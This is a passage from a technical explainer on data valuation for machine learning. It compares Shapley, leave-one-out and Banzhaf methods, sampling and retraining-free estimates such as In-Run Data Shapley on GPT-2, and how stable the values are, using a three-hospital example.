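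Stratified sampling instead gets more information from each sample by estimating the average marginal contribution for each group size separately and then averaging over the sizes. This removes the variance that comes from differences between group sizes. Hospital A's marginal contributions have a variance of 152 squared percentage points, of which 131 comes from these differences, since A adds an average of 30 points to the empty group, 10 to groups of one and 3 to the group of two. The remaining 21 comes from differences among groups of the same size, which stratified sampling does not remove.

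The analyst still has to decide how many samples to take at each group size. Maleki and colleagues make the number proportional to (k + 1)^(2/3) for groups of k others, so larger groups get more samples. They assume that the possible range of marginal contributions grows with group size. In machine learning the range usually shrinks, because a model trained on plenty of data barely changes when more is added. Wu and colleagues' variance-reduced method makes the number of samples proportional to the standard deviation of marginal contributions at each size, which they approximate with a function of the size. They prove that with the best allocation, the variance is never higher than under permutation sampling.

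Some samples take more training runs than others, though. If the analyst draws marginal contributions one at a time, as Maleki and colleagues do in their stratified version, each needs two runs, one with the contributor and one without. A joining order yields n marginal contributions for about n runs, or about one run each. Stratified sampling therefore saves runs only if it cuts the variance by more than half. It easily does so for hospital A, but it may not for contributors whose marginal contributions vary little with group size.

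A method by Zhou and colleagues has the same problem. It takes more samples for contributors whose estimates are least certain, which makes the estimates more equally reliable and helps interchangeable contributors get similar values. But they measure the computation it needs in marginal contributions, not training runs.

### Group testing

Permutation sampling uses each score for at most two contributors: the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. Jia and colleagues' group testing method uses every score to compare all the contributors. The analyst draws a group size k with probability proportional to 1/k + 1/(n − k), picks a random group of that size, and trains on it. To compare contributors i and j, the analyst adds the scores of groups that contain i but not j and subtracts those of groups that contain j but not i. Dividing by the number of groups drawn and multiplying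 by a constant,

Z = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

gives an estimate of φᵢ − φⱼ. The differences and the known total then determine the values.

To keep the combined error of all the values (the square root of the sum of their squared errors) below a fixed limit, the number of runs must grow like n(log n)² for group testing and n² log n for permutation sampling. On photographs of dogs and fish, Jia and colleagues found group testing several orders of magnitude faster for large training sets, though they made the sets of more than 900 photographs by copying the original ones.

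That advantage has not appeared in tests. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) improved the method by adding an imaginary contributor that never changes the score. Because its value is known to be zero, the analyst needs to compare each real contributor only with it. In the paper's tests, even this version was not noticeably more accurate than permutation sampling. Several other teams had already reported the same about the original method.

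One reason is that a group containing both or neither of two contributors gives no information about the difference between their values. With 1,000 contributors, only about 13% of the groups contain exactly one of a given pair. The other reason is that group testing's estimates are noisier. Permutation sampling measures the change in score directly, and this change is usually small, whereas group testing estimates differences by averaging whole scores multiplied by Z. With 1,000 contributors, Z is about 15, so a group with an accuracy of 0.8 enters the average as plus or minus 12, while the values average at most 0.001. The growth rates n(log n)² and n² log n describe how many runs are enough to guarantee a given error, and permutation sampling usually needs far fewer than its guarantee requires.

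Jia and colleagues also proposed a method for cases where most values are close to the average and only a few stand out. On 1,000 handwritten digits, it reached a given error with significantly fewer orders than ordinary permutation sampling, but the advantage shrank as the number of orders grew. Its guarantee holds only if adding data never lowers the score, so it doesn't cover pools with harmful data.

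### DU-Shapley for whole datasets

Discrete uniform Shapley, or DU-Shapley, approximates Shapley values when each contributor supplies a whole dataset. Garrido-Lucero and colleagues observed that with many contributors, a random group drawn as in the Shapley value is about equally likely to contain any share of the total data. They therefore replaced random groups of contributors with random samples of records.

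To value contributor i out of n, the analyst pools the records of all the others and draws samples that are 0, 1, 2, …, n − 1 times the size of the average contributor's dataset. For each sample, the analyst trains once with i's data and once without it. The average difference in score is i's value. If the analyst trains on everyone's data only once, valuing all n contributors takes 2n(n − 1) + 1 runs, which is 181 for 10 contributors, 761 for 20 and 19,801 for 100.

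Garrido-Lucero and colleagues prove that the error approaches zero as the number of contributors grows. The proof covers three kinds of score that depend mainly on the amount of data, which one of them adjusts for noise. They caution that the method may work poorly if some datasets are much larger than others.

Mixing records also hides which contributors overlap. In the overlapping version of the three-client example, clients 1 and 2 hold the same data, so client 1 adds 2/3 if client 2 has not yet joined and nothing otherwise. A random sample of the other two clients' records almost always includes some of client 2's, so client 1 adds nothing to it if a few records are enough to learn each kind of case. DU-Shapley then gives clients 1 and 2 a value of 2/9 each instead of 1/3, and the three values add up to 7/9 instead of 1.

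Garrido-Lucero and colleagues compared DU-Shapley with permutation sampling on real data, sampling as many marginal contributions per contributor as there were contributors. With 20 contributors, DU-Shapley's mean squared error against the exact values was 0.0006 on census data, compared with 0.004 for permutation sampling, and 0.004 on banking data, compared with 0.06. The comparison favours DU-Shapley somewhat, because permutation sampling with 20 joining orders shared by all contributors would take only 381 runs, half as many as DU-Shapley. The errors also look too large for ordinary accuracy scores. A mean squared error of 0.06 means a typical error of about 0.24, but 20 values that add up to at most 1 average at most 0.05. The ratios between the two methods' errors are therefore more informative than the sizes of the errors.

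They also divided three datasets among 100 contributors and tested how well the values identified noisy labels. The F1 scores at the 15% setting follow.

| Dataset | Random | LOO | Data Shapley | DU-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| BBC news | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

DU-Shapley did better than the sampled Data Shapley values on all three, which suggests that the approximation is useful for finding bad data. The result doesn't show that DU-Shapley was closer to the true Shapley values, which nobody can calculate for 100 contributors.

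### Local Shapley

A prediction for one patient often depends on only a few training records. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, uses only the most similar ones. *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to reduce the number of groups. For each validation case, it defines a support set of the training records that can influence the prediction and calculates Shapley values within that set alone. Records outside the set get zero for that case.

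The supports of different validation cases often overlap, so the same group of examples can come up many times. The exact version of the method trains a model once on each distinct group, scores it on every validation case whose support contains that group, and uses each score to update the values of all the examples in that support. Suppose two validation cases have supports of ten examples each, with six in common. Each support has 1,024 subsets, including the empty one, and they share 64, so the method needs 1,984 training runs. Calculating every marginal contribution separately would take about 20,000. Yang and colleagues prove that every correct algorithm must score each distinct group at least once.

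For larger supports, they sample groups and reuse the trained models in the same way. They compared this version with four other methods on four small tasks. The table gives the training runs, in millions, for this version and three of the others:

| Model and data | Plain sampling | Truncated | Local, no reuse | Local, with reuse | Time saved by the last, against plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
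| Nearest neighbours, digits | 1,126 | 65.1 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 2,400-fold |
| Decision tree, flowers | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 13-fold |
| Kernel classifier, breast cancer | 81.7 | 4.9 | 32 | 0.4 | 400-fold |
| Graph neural network, citations | 28.2 | 23.8 | 12.0 | 1.7 | 28-fold |

The billion runs in the first row were possible only because training a nearest-neighbour classifier just means storing the examples. In the third row, each support contained about 30% of the training data, and restricting the groups without reusing models took more runs than truncation did.

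The local values differ from ordinary Shapley values, and their correlation with plain-sampling estimates ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 across the four tasks. On the digits, the correlation rose from 0.44 with one example in each support to 0.90 with 20. Part of the difference comes from the method itself, because the supports come from a model trained on all the data. In a group of three examples, the nearest neighbours may be too distant to matter in the full dataset. Ordinary Shapley values give such small groups heavy weight, while the local version ignores their distant members.

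Some of the difference may also be sampling error. All the methods stopped once the latest 100 samples changed the estimates by less than 5% on average, but this change shrinks faster than the error. After 10,000 independent samples, it is typically about a tenth of the error, so a 5% change is compatible with errors of around 50%. The reuse formula can also bias the estimates for trees, kernels and graphs, although Yang and colleagues state that it does not. The weights it gives to reused scores are correct only if all supports have the same size, which is true for nearest neighbours but generally not for the other three.

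Despite these differences, the local values worked well for choosing data. On the digits, training on the top-ranked 10% of examples gave about 70% accuracy when the ranking used local values with supports of ten, compared with 60% when it used values from plain sampling.

Yang and colleagues warn that the approximation may be worse for models in which every example affects every prediction, as in some neural networks. It also saves few runs when the pool has only a few large contributors. A hospital with thousands of patients has records similar to almost any new case, so it would belong to nearly every support, and hardly any groups would drop out of the calculation. With ten such hospitals, though, the analyst can do all 1,023 runs. For thousands of single records and a model that is slow to train, even the reduced number of runs is usually too high, so the analyst needs a method that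 never retrains the model.

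## Estimating values without retraining

If retraining the real model is impractical, an analyst can calculate exact values for a simpler model, or train the real model once and estimate the values from what happens during that run or from the finished model.

### Nearest-neighbour surrogates

A K-nearest-neighbour (KNN) classifier finds the K training examples most similar to a new case and predicts from their labels. It needs no training, and the Shapley values of its training examples have an exact formula. For one validation case, let the score v(S) be the number of the K nearest examples in group S whose labels match that case's label, divided by K.

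Number the n training examples from the nearest, 1, to the farthest, n. Let aᵢ be 1 if example i has the same label as the validation case and 0 if not. In 2019, Jia and colleagues showed that if n is at least K, the Shapley values follow from a recursion that starts with the farthest example:

φₙ = aₙ / n

φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + (aᵢ − aᵢ₊₁)/K × min(K, i)/i

The recursion works because examples i and i + 1 are next to each other in the list. Replacing example i + 1 with example i changes the score only if the group contains fewer than K of the i − 1 closer examples, and the change is then (aᵢ − aᵢ₊₁)/K. In the Shapley average, the number of closer examples in the group is equally likely to be anything from 0 to i − 1, so it is below K with probability min(K, i)/i.

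The LOO formula is simpler. If one of the K nearest examples leaves, example K + 1 takes its place, so

LOOᵢ = (aᵢ − aₖ₊₁)/K for the K nearest examples, and 0 for all others.

Suppose K = 2 and only the second of four training examples has a wrong label. The recursion gives φ₄ = 1/4 and φ₃ = 1/4, then φ₂ = 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4 and φ₁ = −1/4 + 1/2 = 1/4. The table also shows what happens if the third label is wrong too.

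| Example | Shapley, 2nd wrong | LOO, 2nd wrong | Shapley, 2nd and 3rd wrong | LOO, 2nd and 3rd wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| 2 | −1/4 | −1/2 | −1/12 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0 | −1/12 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

Both rules identify a single wrong label. When two labels are wrong, LOO gives the second example a value of zero because its replacement would be just as wrong, and LOO no longer separates the wrong labels from the correct fourth one. The Shapley values add up to 1/2 in both cases, the full group's score.

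For a whole validation set, the analyst averages each example's values over the cases. Most of the computation is measuring distances and sorting, and the sorting takes about n log n operations per case. Distances between raw images are a poor guide to similarity, so Wu and colleagues first convert each image into features with an existing neural network. That network must be trained on other data, because otherwise an example could still influence the features after the analyst had removed it from a group. When Wu and colleagues valued training images for ResNet-18, KNN-Shapley was several orders of magnitude faster than truncated Monte Carlo on large training sets.

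### Does a higher value predict a more useful example?

A buyer may want to use a valued example in a new dataset. In *Scalability vs. Utility*, Wu and colleagues therefore ask whether the example with the higher value is also the better one to add to a random set T. A rule preserves the order of examples i and j, which have different values, if

(valueᵢ − valueⱼ) × E[v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j})] > 0,

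where E is the average over random draws of T. Their theorem covers a KNN classifier and a single validation case. It assumes that, for every training example, there is a chance greater than some positive δ of drawing another example at least as far from the validation case. Under these conditions, the theorem states that KNN-Shapley preserves the order of every pair, while KNN-LOO does so only for pairs among the K nearest examples.

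Most of this can be explained by what happens when one example replaces another. Replacing the farther of two examples with the nearer one never lowers any group's score if the nearer one has the right label, and never raises it if the nearer one has the wrong label. The difference between their Shapley values is an average of the effects of such replacements, so the nearer example's value is never lower than the farther one's in the first case and never higher in the second. The same is true of LOO values, whose difference is the effect of that replacement in the full group. But LOO produces many ties because it gives zero to every example outside the K nearest. With 10,000 training examples and K = 10, at least 9,990 have a LOO value of zero for any one validation case.

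The argument also shows that the stated assumption is slightly too weak. Two correctly labelled examples can have different Shapley values because a wrong label lies between them in the training set. If T never contains such a wrong label, the two examples are equally useful to T, and the product above is zero.

With several validation cases, the guarantee for KNN-Shapley holds only if the two examples have the same order on every case. The guarantee for KNN-LOO also requires both examples to be among the K nearest to every case, which is rare in a varied validation set. The theorem does not cover other kinds of model.

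Wu and colleagues also included the KNN values in their test with two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS. They kept only the training images with positive values and trained a logistic regression on them. The table gives the model's accuracy on images from the target collection.

| Training images kept | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31.70% | 23.35% |
| Positive KNN-Shapley | 47.00% | 29.80% |
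| Positive Data Shapley, by truncated Monte Carlo | 44.90% | 29.55% |
| Positive KNN-LOO | 37.40% | 24.50% |
| Positive LOO | 29.40% | 23.53% |

KNN-Shapley did slightly better than the estimated Shapley values of the logistic regression itself. A likely reason is that the KNN values are exact, while the estimates contain sampling error and truncation bias. The result shows that the surrogate can be used to choose useful data, but not that it gives the right payments. KNN-Shapley values divide the score of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can differ considerably from the score of the buyer's model.

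The surrogate can also fail at choosing data. Ma and colleagues valued 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and found that removing those with the highest KNN-Shapley values had nearly the same effect on accuracy as removing those with the lowest. They suggest that the distances do not capture the photographs' more complex features.

For language models, *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Large Language Models Using Transferred Shapley Values* (2023) uses a linear classifier as the surrogate. The classifier takes the language model's internal representations of the texts as input, so training it amounts to fine-tuning only the last layer. The method estimates Shapley values for this classifier by sampling, removes the examples that harm it, and fine-tunes the full model on the rest. This still requires many training runs, but only of a small model. The method also assumes that data harmful to the last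 layer harms the whole model.

### Influence functions

Gradient methods use the real model without retraining it. The loss measures a model's errors, and its gradient describes how the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on training example z, and g(val) the gradient of the loss on the validation set.

An influence function estimates how the trained parameters would shift without z, and from that how much the validation loss would rise. If the score is the negative of the validation loss, then

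LOO(z) ≈ (1/n) × g(val)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Cook's method for linear regression likewise calculates the effect of deleting a point from the original fit. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang extended the idea to modern machine learning in 2017.

H is the main obstacle because it has one row and one column for each parameter. For GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, it would have about 15 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang's approximation avoids building the matrix. The number of operations it takes is proportional to the number of examples times the number of parameters, which Wu and colleagues still consider computationally demanding for large networks. Other researchers drop H and use only the product of the two gradients. Ma and colleagues did this and found the results less stable across datasets than those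 of other methods.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is often false for neural networks, and that removing z barely changes the parameters, which is false for large contributors. Influences also add up across examples, so, like LOO values, they understate how much performance drops when both hospital A and hospital B are removed in the three-hospital example.

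### Gradient Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou's gradient Shapley, or G-Shapley, estimates Shapley values by training on the examples one at a time in a random order. It takes one training step on each example, credits the example with the resulting change in performance, and averages the credits over many orders. Each order takes one pass through the data, whereas permutation sampling would need a separate training run at every position. But a model that has seen each example once may be far from fully trained, and its performance still has to be measured after every step. Wu and colleagues found that G-Shapley and truncated Monte Carlo could both run in a reasonable time on up to about 1,000 examples with simple models, but not on larger datasets or with deep networks.

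### In-Run Data Shapley

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, calculate values during the training run that produces the model. Neural networks learn in many small steps, each using a batch of examples. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a step subtracts the sum of the batch's gradients, multiplied by a learning rate η, from the parameters w. In-Run Data Shapley treats each step as a separate game among the examples in its batch. The score of a group S at step t is the fall in validation loss if only that group contributes to the step:

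vₜ(S) = ℓ(wₜ) − ℓ(wₜ − η Σ g(z)),

where ℓ is the validation loss and the sum runs over the examples in S. An example's total value is the sum of its Shapley values over all the steps.

Because each step is small, the change in loss is close to a straight-line approximation:

vₜ(S) ≈ η Σ g(val) · g(z).

Each example adds η g(val) · g(z) to the score, whatever else is in the group. This is therefore both its LOO value and its Shapley value at step t, and its value under every other semivalue. It is positive if learning from z also reduces the validation loss. (Wang and colleagues define the score as a rise in loss, so their formulas have the opposite sign.)

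Suppose a batch contains one record from each of the three hospitals, and these products are 3, 3 and −1 thousandths of a unit of loss. The full batch scores 5, and without A's record it scores 2, so A's LOO value is 3. A's record also adds 3 whatever order the records join in, so its Shapley value is 3 as well. The total score for the run is a sum of such steps, so LOO and Shapley also give the same values over the whole run.

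It matters again if the approximation includes the curvature of the loss, which makes examples in a batch interact. Let H now be the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. The second-order Shapley value at one step is

η g(val) · g(z) − (η²/2) × g(z)ᵀ H Σ g(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole batch, including z. Suppose a batch consists of two identical examples that reduce the loss by 9.5 units alone and 18 together. Their Shapley values are 9 each and their LOO values 8.5. As with hospitals A and B, Shapley subtracts half of the overlap from each, and LOO subtracts all of it. The first-order formula ignores curvature and gives each of them 10.

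### What the in-run score leaves out

When the in-run score of S is computed, each step starts from parameters wₜ trained on everyone's data, and only that step's update is restricted to S, so the result is not the score of a model trained on S alone. The values therefore measure contributions to one particular model, including the effects of its random starting point and batch order, whereas retraining-based values average over models trained on different groups.

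The order of the training data affects how overlapping data is credited. If hospital A's records all come before hospital B's nearly identical ones, A gets most of the credit because the model has already learned most of the material when it reaches B's. With random batches, two large hospitals with such similar data would get similar totals, but two identical single records could still get quite different values. In the first-order version, a hospital's value is the sum of its records' values, so merging or splitting hospitals doesn't change the total credit for their records if the training run stays the same.

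The validation data must also be available before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out. If buyers specify their tasks only later, Wang and colleagues suggest approximating the values from copies of the model saved during training.

### Cost and results on GPT-2

Computing a separate gradient for each example would be slow. In a simple layer of a neural network, however, an example's gradient is the product of two shorter lists: the layer's input a, and the gradient b of the loss with respect to its output. The product of two examples' gradients is then

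(a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂).

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. Ordinary training already produces a and b, so the analyst only has to add the validation data to each batch. Wang and colleagues found that the first-order version took about as long as ordinary training, and the second-order version about twice as long.

The test of the approximation used GPT-2 small, trained on a version of the Pile, a large text collection, with copyrighted material removed. It compared the approximate and actual changes in loss after one training step for random groups of examples. After outliers were discarded, the first-order error was generally below 10% and the second-order error below 4%. The test did not compare the final values with those from retraining.

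In a run on about 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 16% of the texts had negative second-order values. Many were of low quality, though others may have differed from the validation texts. A new model trained without the negative-value texts reached a fixed test loss in about 25% fewer steps. Removing texts chosen by an influence function also helped, but slightly less. The saving does not make up for the compute used in the first training run unless the cleaned data is used to train several later models.

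The values also changed during training. With mathematical text as the validation data, general web pages had positive values in the first few steps, then negative ones, and finally values near zero. Similarly, hospital C's records in the three-hospital example help a model trained on nothing else but harm one already trained on good data.

Another test used paraphrases of training texts as validation data. When the paraphrase was a newly written text on a loosely similar topic, the original training text ranked about 146th of 320,000 by first-order value, 292nd by influence function and 20,917th by word overlap. Wang and colleagues conclude that text owners may deserve payment even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The ranks support the claim that the method detects more than copied words, but nobody measured how much worse the model would perform without those texts.

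### Values for the Adam optimizer

Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it, which rescales each parameter's update using averages of past gradients, so the effects of individual examples no longer simply add up. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a variant of Adam but calculated the values as if they had used SGD.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, tested how much the choice of optimizer matters. In their summary, they report a correlation of only 0.11 between SGD-based values and true contributions under Adam. Within a single Adam run, however, values from the SGD formula had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects of one-step updates. They also estimated values by truncated Monte Carlo, once with SGD and once with Adam, and the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.06. Some of that disagreement could be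 sampling error, since such estimates vary even when the optimizer stays the same.

The formula for Adam holds the optimizer's record of past gradients fixed and calculates the effect of the update each example would cause. Its results had a correlation above 0.99 with explicit one-step Adam updates, but as with the SGD version, the comparison covers only single steps, not whole training runs. A faster version kept 95% of normal training speed on GPT-2 small.

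The practical tests are less conclusive. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 5,000 sentences to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then removed some of the sentences and retrained it.

| Share removed | Adam, lowest values | Adam, random | SGD, lowest values | SGD, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| 20% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 82.3% | 77.1% |
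| 30% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 71.2% | 67.6% |

The paper cites the lower accuracy in the SGD columns as evidence against using SGD values with Adam, but the final models in those columns were also trained with SGD, so the columns do not test that combination. The gain over random removal was larger with SGD than with Adam. With Adam and 20% of the data removed, the gain was about three more of the 872 validation sentences correct.

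The two teams' paraphrase tests also gave different results. In Wang and colleagues' test, the SGD formula ranked the original text first among 320,000 when the validation text contained part of it word for word. In Ding and colleagues' test, on a smaller model and a different dataset, the SGD formula ranked the original 166th on average among about 1,000 texts, while the Adam formula ranked it 3rd. The optimizer alone cannot explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues also trained with a form of Adam.

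### Unlearning a contributor's data

In-Run Data Shapley requires access to the training run, but the unlearning shortcut that Ma and colleagues tested on wrong labels starts from the finished model. They train the model to predict a group's data badly, then use its performance as an estimate of v for everyone else's data. To limit the damage to the rest of the model's knowledge, they penalize moving the parameters far from their original values and changing the outputs on the test set.

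Their largest test used GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on three million texts from three sources. Unlearning one million texts took 5.4 minutes, while training on that many took 17.7 hours. The test set was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly.

For analysts who have the model but only one contributor's data, Ma and colleagues treat all the other contributors as a single player. The Shapley value in this two-player game is the average of what the contributor's data achieves alone and its LOO value. The first requires training a model on that data, and the second comes from unlearning it. Even if computed exactly, the values for the three hospitals would be 16.5 points for A, 16.5 for B and 4.5 for C. These add up to 37.5, more than the pool's gain of 31, because each value comes from a different two-player game.

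Ma and colleagues compared these values with the same two-player values calculated by retraining. The rank correlation was 0.28 for ten parts of CIFAR-10, 0.16 for ten parts of Fashion-MNIST and 0.14 for the text sources. They call the method reliable, but these correlations are too low to support payments. The image tests were difficult because random parts of the same dataset have almost equal values. The text sources did differ, but there were only three.

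### Merging fine-tuned models

*Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging* (2026) estimates group scores from models that the sellers train themselves. Each seller fine-tunes the same base model on its own data. To score a group, the buyer combines its members' models by task arithmetic, which adds the changes that fine-tuning made to the parameters:

θ(S) = θ₀ + λ Σ (θᵢ − θ₀).

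Here θ₀ is the base model, θᵢ is seller i's model, and λ scales the total change. The merged model's performance replaces v(S) in the Shapley formula, so valuing n sellers takes only n fine-tuning runs. The paper supports this substitution with a theorem that connects merging to training one model on several tasks. Sellers do not have to share their raw data, but merging uses their individual models, so the paper adds a protocol to keep those models private.

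This approximation works poorly when sellers' data overlap. If two sellers have identical data, their datasets change the model in the same way, and adding them doubles the change, even though training on both datasets together would give much the same model as training on one. Averaging the changes would fix this, but it would also halve each seller's contribution when the model learns different things from the two datasets.

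### Reconstructing scores in preference training

Developers also train language models on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt with one marked as better. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, reconstruct group scores for a family of such training methods. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives response y to a prompt, and πᵢ(y) the probability after training on source i alone. For a group S, their reconstructed score for the response is

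log π₀(y) + Σ [log πᵢ(y) − log π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over the sources in S.

This formula ranks responses exactly as a model trained on the sources one after another would, if every stage of training reached its unique best solution. In that case, each source shifts the relative log-probabilities of two responses by a fixed amount, whichever sources came before it. Real training doesn't fully reach those solutions, so Tamine and colleagues tested the formula on nine sources from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated responses, using small models from four families. They trained models on groups of three, six and nine sources in several orders. The reconstructed gaps between better and worse responses differed from the trained models' gaps by at most twice the difference between two ordinary training runs with different random seeds.

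The method therefore needs nine training runs instead of 511. Tamine and colleagues still evaluated every group, but this only required adding up log-probabilities and choosing the highest-scoring response from a fixed list. They then used three programs called reward models to rate the chosen responses. The resulting Shapley values were broadly consistent across the three models, and several sources had values near zero.

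LOO and Shapley still differ here because the ratings of the chosen responses are not additive across sources, even though the log-probabilities are. If either of two sources alone is enough to make the model choose the better response, LOO again gives both zero.

The tests compare the formula with training on one source after another, which may not match how a developer trains. If two sources are identical, the formula applies their shift twice, whereas ideal training on the pooled data would apply it once. The method also scores only complete, existing responses. It does not produce a model that can write new ones, so it cannot value a source by the quality of text a jointly trained model would generate.

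## Checking whether the values are stable enough to pay on

Errors in the scores carry over into contributors' values, even when the calculation is exact. A score depends on the cases in the validation set, randomness in training, and choices the analyst could reasonably have made differently. Each of these can change a contributor's value by more than the amount in dispute.

### Too few validation cases

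Hospital C's LOO value in the three-hospital example is −1 point. With 1,000 validation cases, that is a difference of ten cases between the model trained on all three hospitals and the one trained on A and B. Suppose the two models differ in correctness on 80 cases (8%), with only the first model right on 35 and only the second right on 45. The standard error of the difference, meaning its typical distance from what a very large validation set would show, is about

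√(0.08/1,000) = 0.9 percentage points.

A 95% interval for C's LOO value therefore runs from about −2.8 to 0.8, so it is unclear whether C harms the model. At the same rate of disagreement, A's value of 3 is clearly above zero. The analyst would need about 3,100 cases for the interval around −1 to exclude zero, and about 6,300 for a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of one point.

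This calculation accounts for both models being tested on the same cases. If both were around 80% accurate, treating their accuracies as independent would double the standard error to about 1.8 points.

A similar check works for a hospital's Shapley value, which is the average of its values for the individual validation cases. Its standard error is the standard deviation of those values divided by the square root of the number of cases, and calculating it requires no extra training. Suppose C's own model and the baseline prediction differ in correctness on 30% of the cases, and the other pairs of models in C's Shapley value differ on 8%. C's Shapley value of 2.33 points then has a standard error of at most 1.2 points. This makes C's positive Shapley value better established than its negative LOO value, but only because the Shapley value depends so heavily on the comparison between C's data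 and no data.

In *Data Valuation in the Absence of a Reliable Validation Set*, Jahagirdar, Wang and Jia (2024) valued 1,000 census records using five validation sets of 200 cases each, all drawn from the same population. Many records had a positive Data Shapley value with one set and a negative value with another. The changes were large enough to reorder the records, and affected both clean and mislabelled ones.

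### Chance in training

Neural network training starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order, so two runs on the same data usually get different scores. If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, a LOO value computed from one run with the contributor's data and one without has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. This noise may not shrink as the pool grows, although LOO values typically do.

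Using the same random seed for both runs makes the result repeatable but does not remove the error. Every LOO value is also calculated from the same full-group score. If that score is 1 point too high by chance, every LOO value is 1 point too high. This doesn't change the ranking, but it adds 10 points to the total for ten contributors.

The remedy is to define v(S) as the expected score over training runs and estimate it by averaging many runs. With 32 runs for each group, the standard deviation of a LOO value falls from 1.4 points to 0.25. For three hospitals, that takes 128 runs. Averaging does not remove the error due to the particular sample of validation cases, because every run is scored on the same cases.

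The exact Shapley value already averages out some of the noise because it combines several groups. With one run per group and the same noise, its standard deviation for the three hospitals is 0.67 points.

### Data Banzhaf

Wang and Jia looked for the semivalue whose ranking is hardest to overturn with errors in the scores. Their answer was the Banzhaf value, which gives every group the same weight:

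βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all groups S without i. Hospital A adds 30 to the empty group, 2 to B, 18 to C and 3 to B and C together, so its Banzhaf value is 53/4 = 13.25. B's is the same, and C's is (10 − 2 − 2 − 1)/4 = 1.25. The total is 27.75 instead of 31, because the Banzhaf value does not satisfy efficiency.

Wang and Jia measure robustness by the safety margin. Suppose that, at every group size, contributor i adds at least τ more to a group's score, on average, than contributor j does. The safety margin is the smallest error in the groups' scores that could tie or reverse the two contributors' ranking, measured as the square root of the sum of squared errors over all groups. They prove that no semivalue has a larger safety margin than Banzhaf. The table shows the margins as multiples of LOO's, calculated from their formulas.

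| Contributors | LOO | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 20 | 1 | 13 | 512 |

With three contributors, Banzhaf has no advantage over Shapley. The gap between A and C is 12 points under both rules, and both use the same formula to calculate it from the scores.

Banzhaf's margin is huge for larger pools, but the number of scores doubles with each new contributor, so the combined error grows along with the margin. The theorem guarantees that the ranking stays the same if the error in each score is a modest fraction of τ. It allows for errors of any kind, even deliberate ones, which Wang and Jia acknowledge may be too pessimistic when the source of the errors is known. If the errors are independent, the margins also show how well each rule averages them out, but only if the analyst trains a model on every group, which takes about a million runs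 for 20 contributors.

In practice, the analyst samples groups, and Banzhaf also has the advantage that every training run helps to estimate every contributor's value. Each contributor joins a random group with probability one half, and its estimated value is the average score of the groups that contain it minus the average score of those that don't. For hospital A, using all eight groups, that is 30.25 − 17 = 13.25. Wang and Jia prove that Banzhaf is the only semivalue that can be written as such a difference between plain averages.

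In one stability test, CIFAR-10 photographs were valued five times with a neural network, with only the random seed changed between runs. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. Under leave-one-out and Shapley, fewer than 10% of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked images kept that status in all five runs. Whole hospitals should be easier to rank than these single images.

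Values can be stable without being useful. Paying by number of records, for example, would be perfectly stable. Wang and Jia therefore also tested whether the values were useful, on 13 datasets with networks trained by Adam. When they used the values to decide how often to train on each example, Banzhaf led to higher accuracy than Shapley on 12 datasets and tied on one, but the average gain was under one percentage point. They also report that Banzhaf performed best overall at finding flipped labels. It beat Shapley on eight datasets and lost on four, but its average F1 over all 13 was 0.33, compared with 0.35 for Shapley. LOO averaged 0.12, close to the 0.10 expected from random flagging.

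### Changing the score

Suppose one hospital's records prevent four missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients but cause one false alarm, while another's prevent two missed diagnoses and one false alarm. If a false alarm counts c times as much as a missed diagnosis, the hospitals' values are 4 − c and 2 + c. The first hospital ranks higher if c is below 1, and the second ranks higher if c is above 1.

Two scores can rank all models in the same order and still give contributors different values. Suppose the buyer's revenue grows with the square of the gain in accuracy. Rescaled so that the full group still scores 31, the Shapley values of the three hospitals become 15.9, 15.9 and −0.8, so C's value turns negative. C's Banzhaf value also turns negative, going from 1.25 to −1.6, and its LOO value goes from −1 to −2. Diehl and Wilson point out that a transformation that preserves the order of the scores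 can't change a LOO ranking. Each LOO value is the full group's score minus the score without one contributor, and the transformation keeps the latter scores in the same order.

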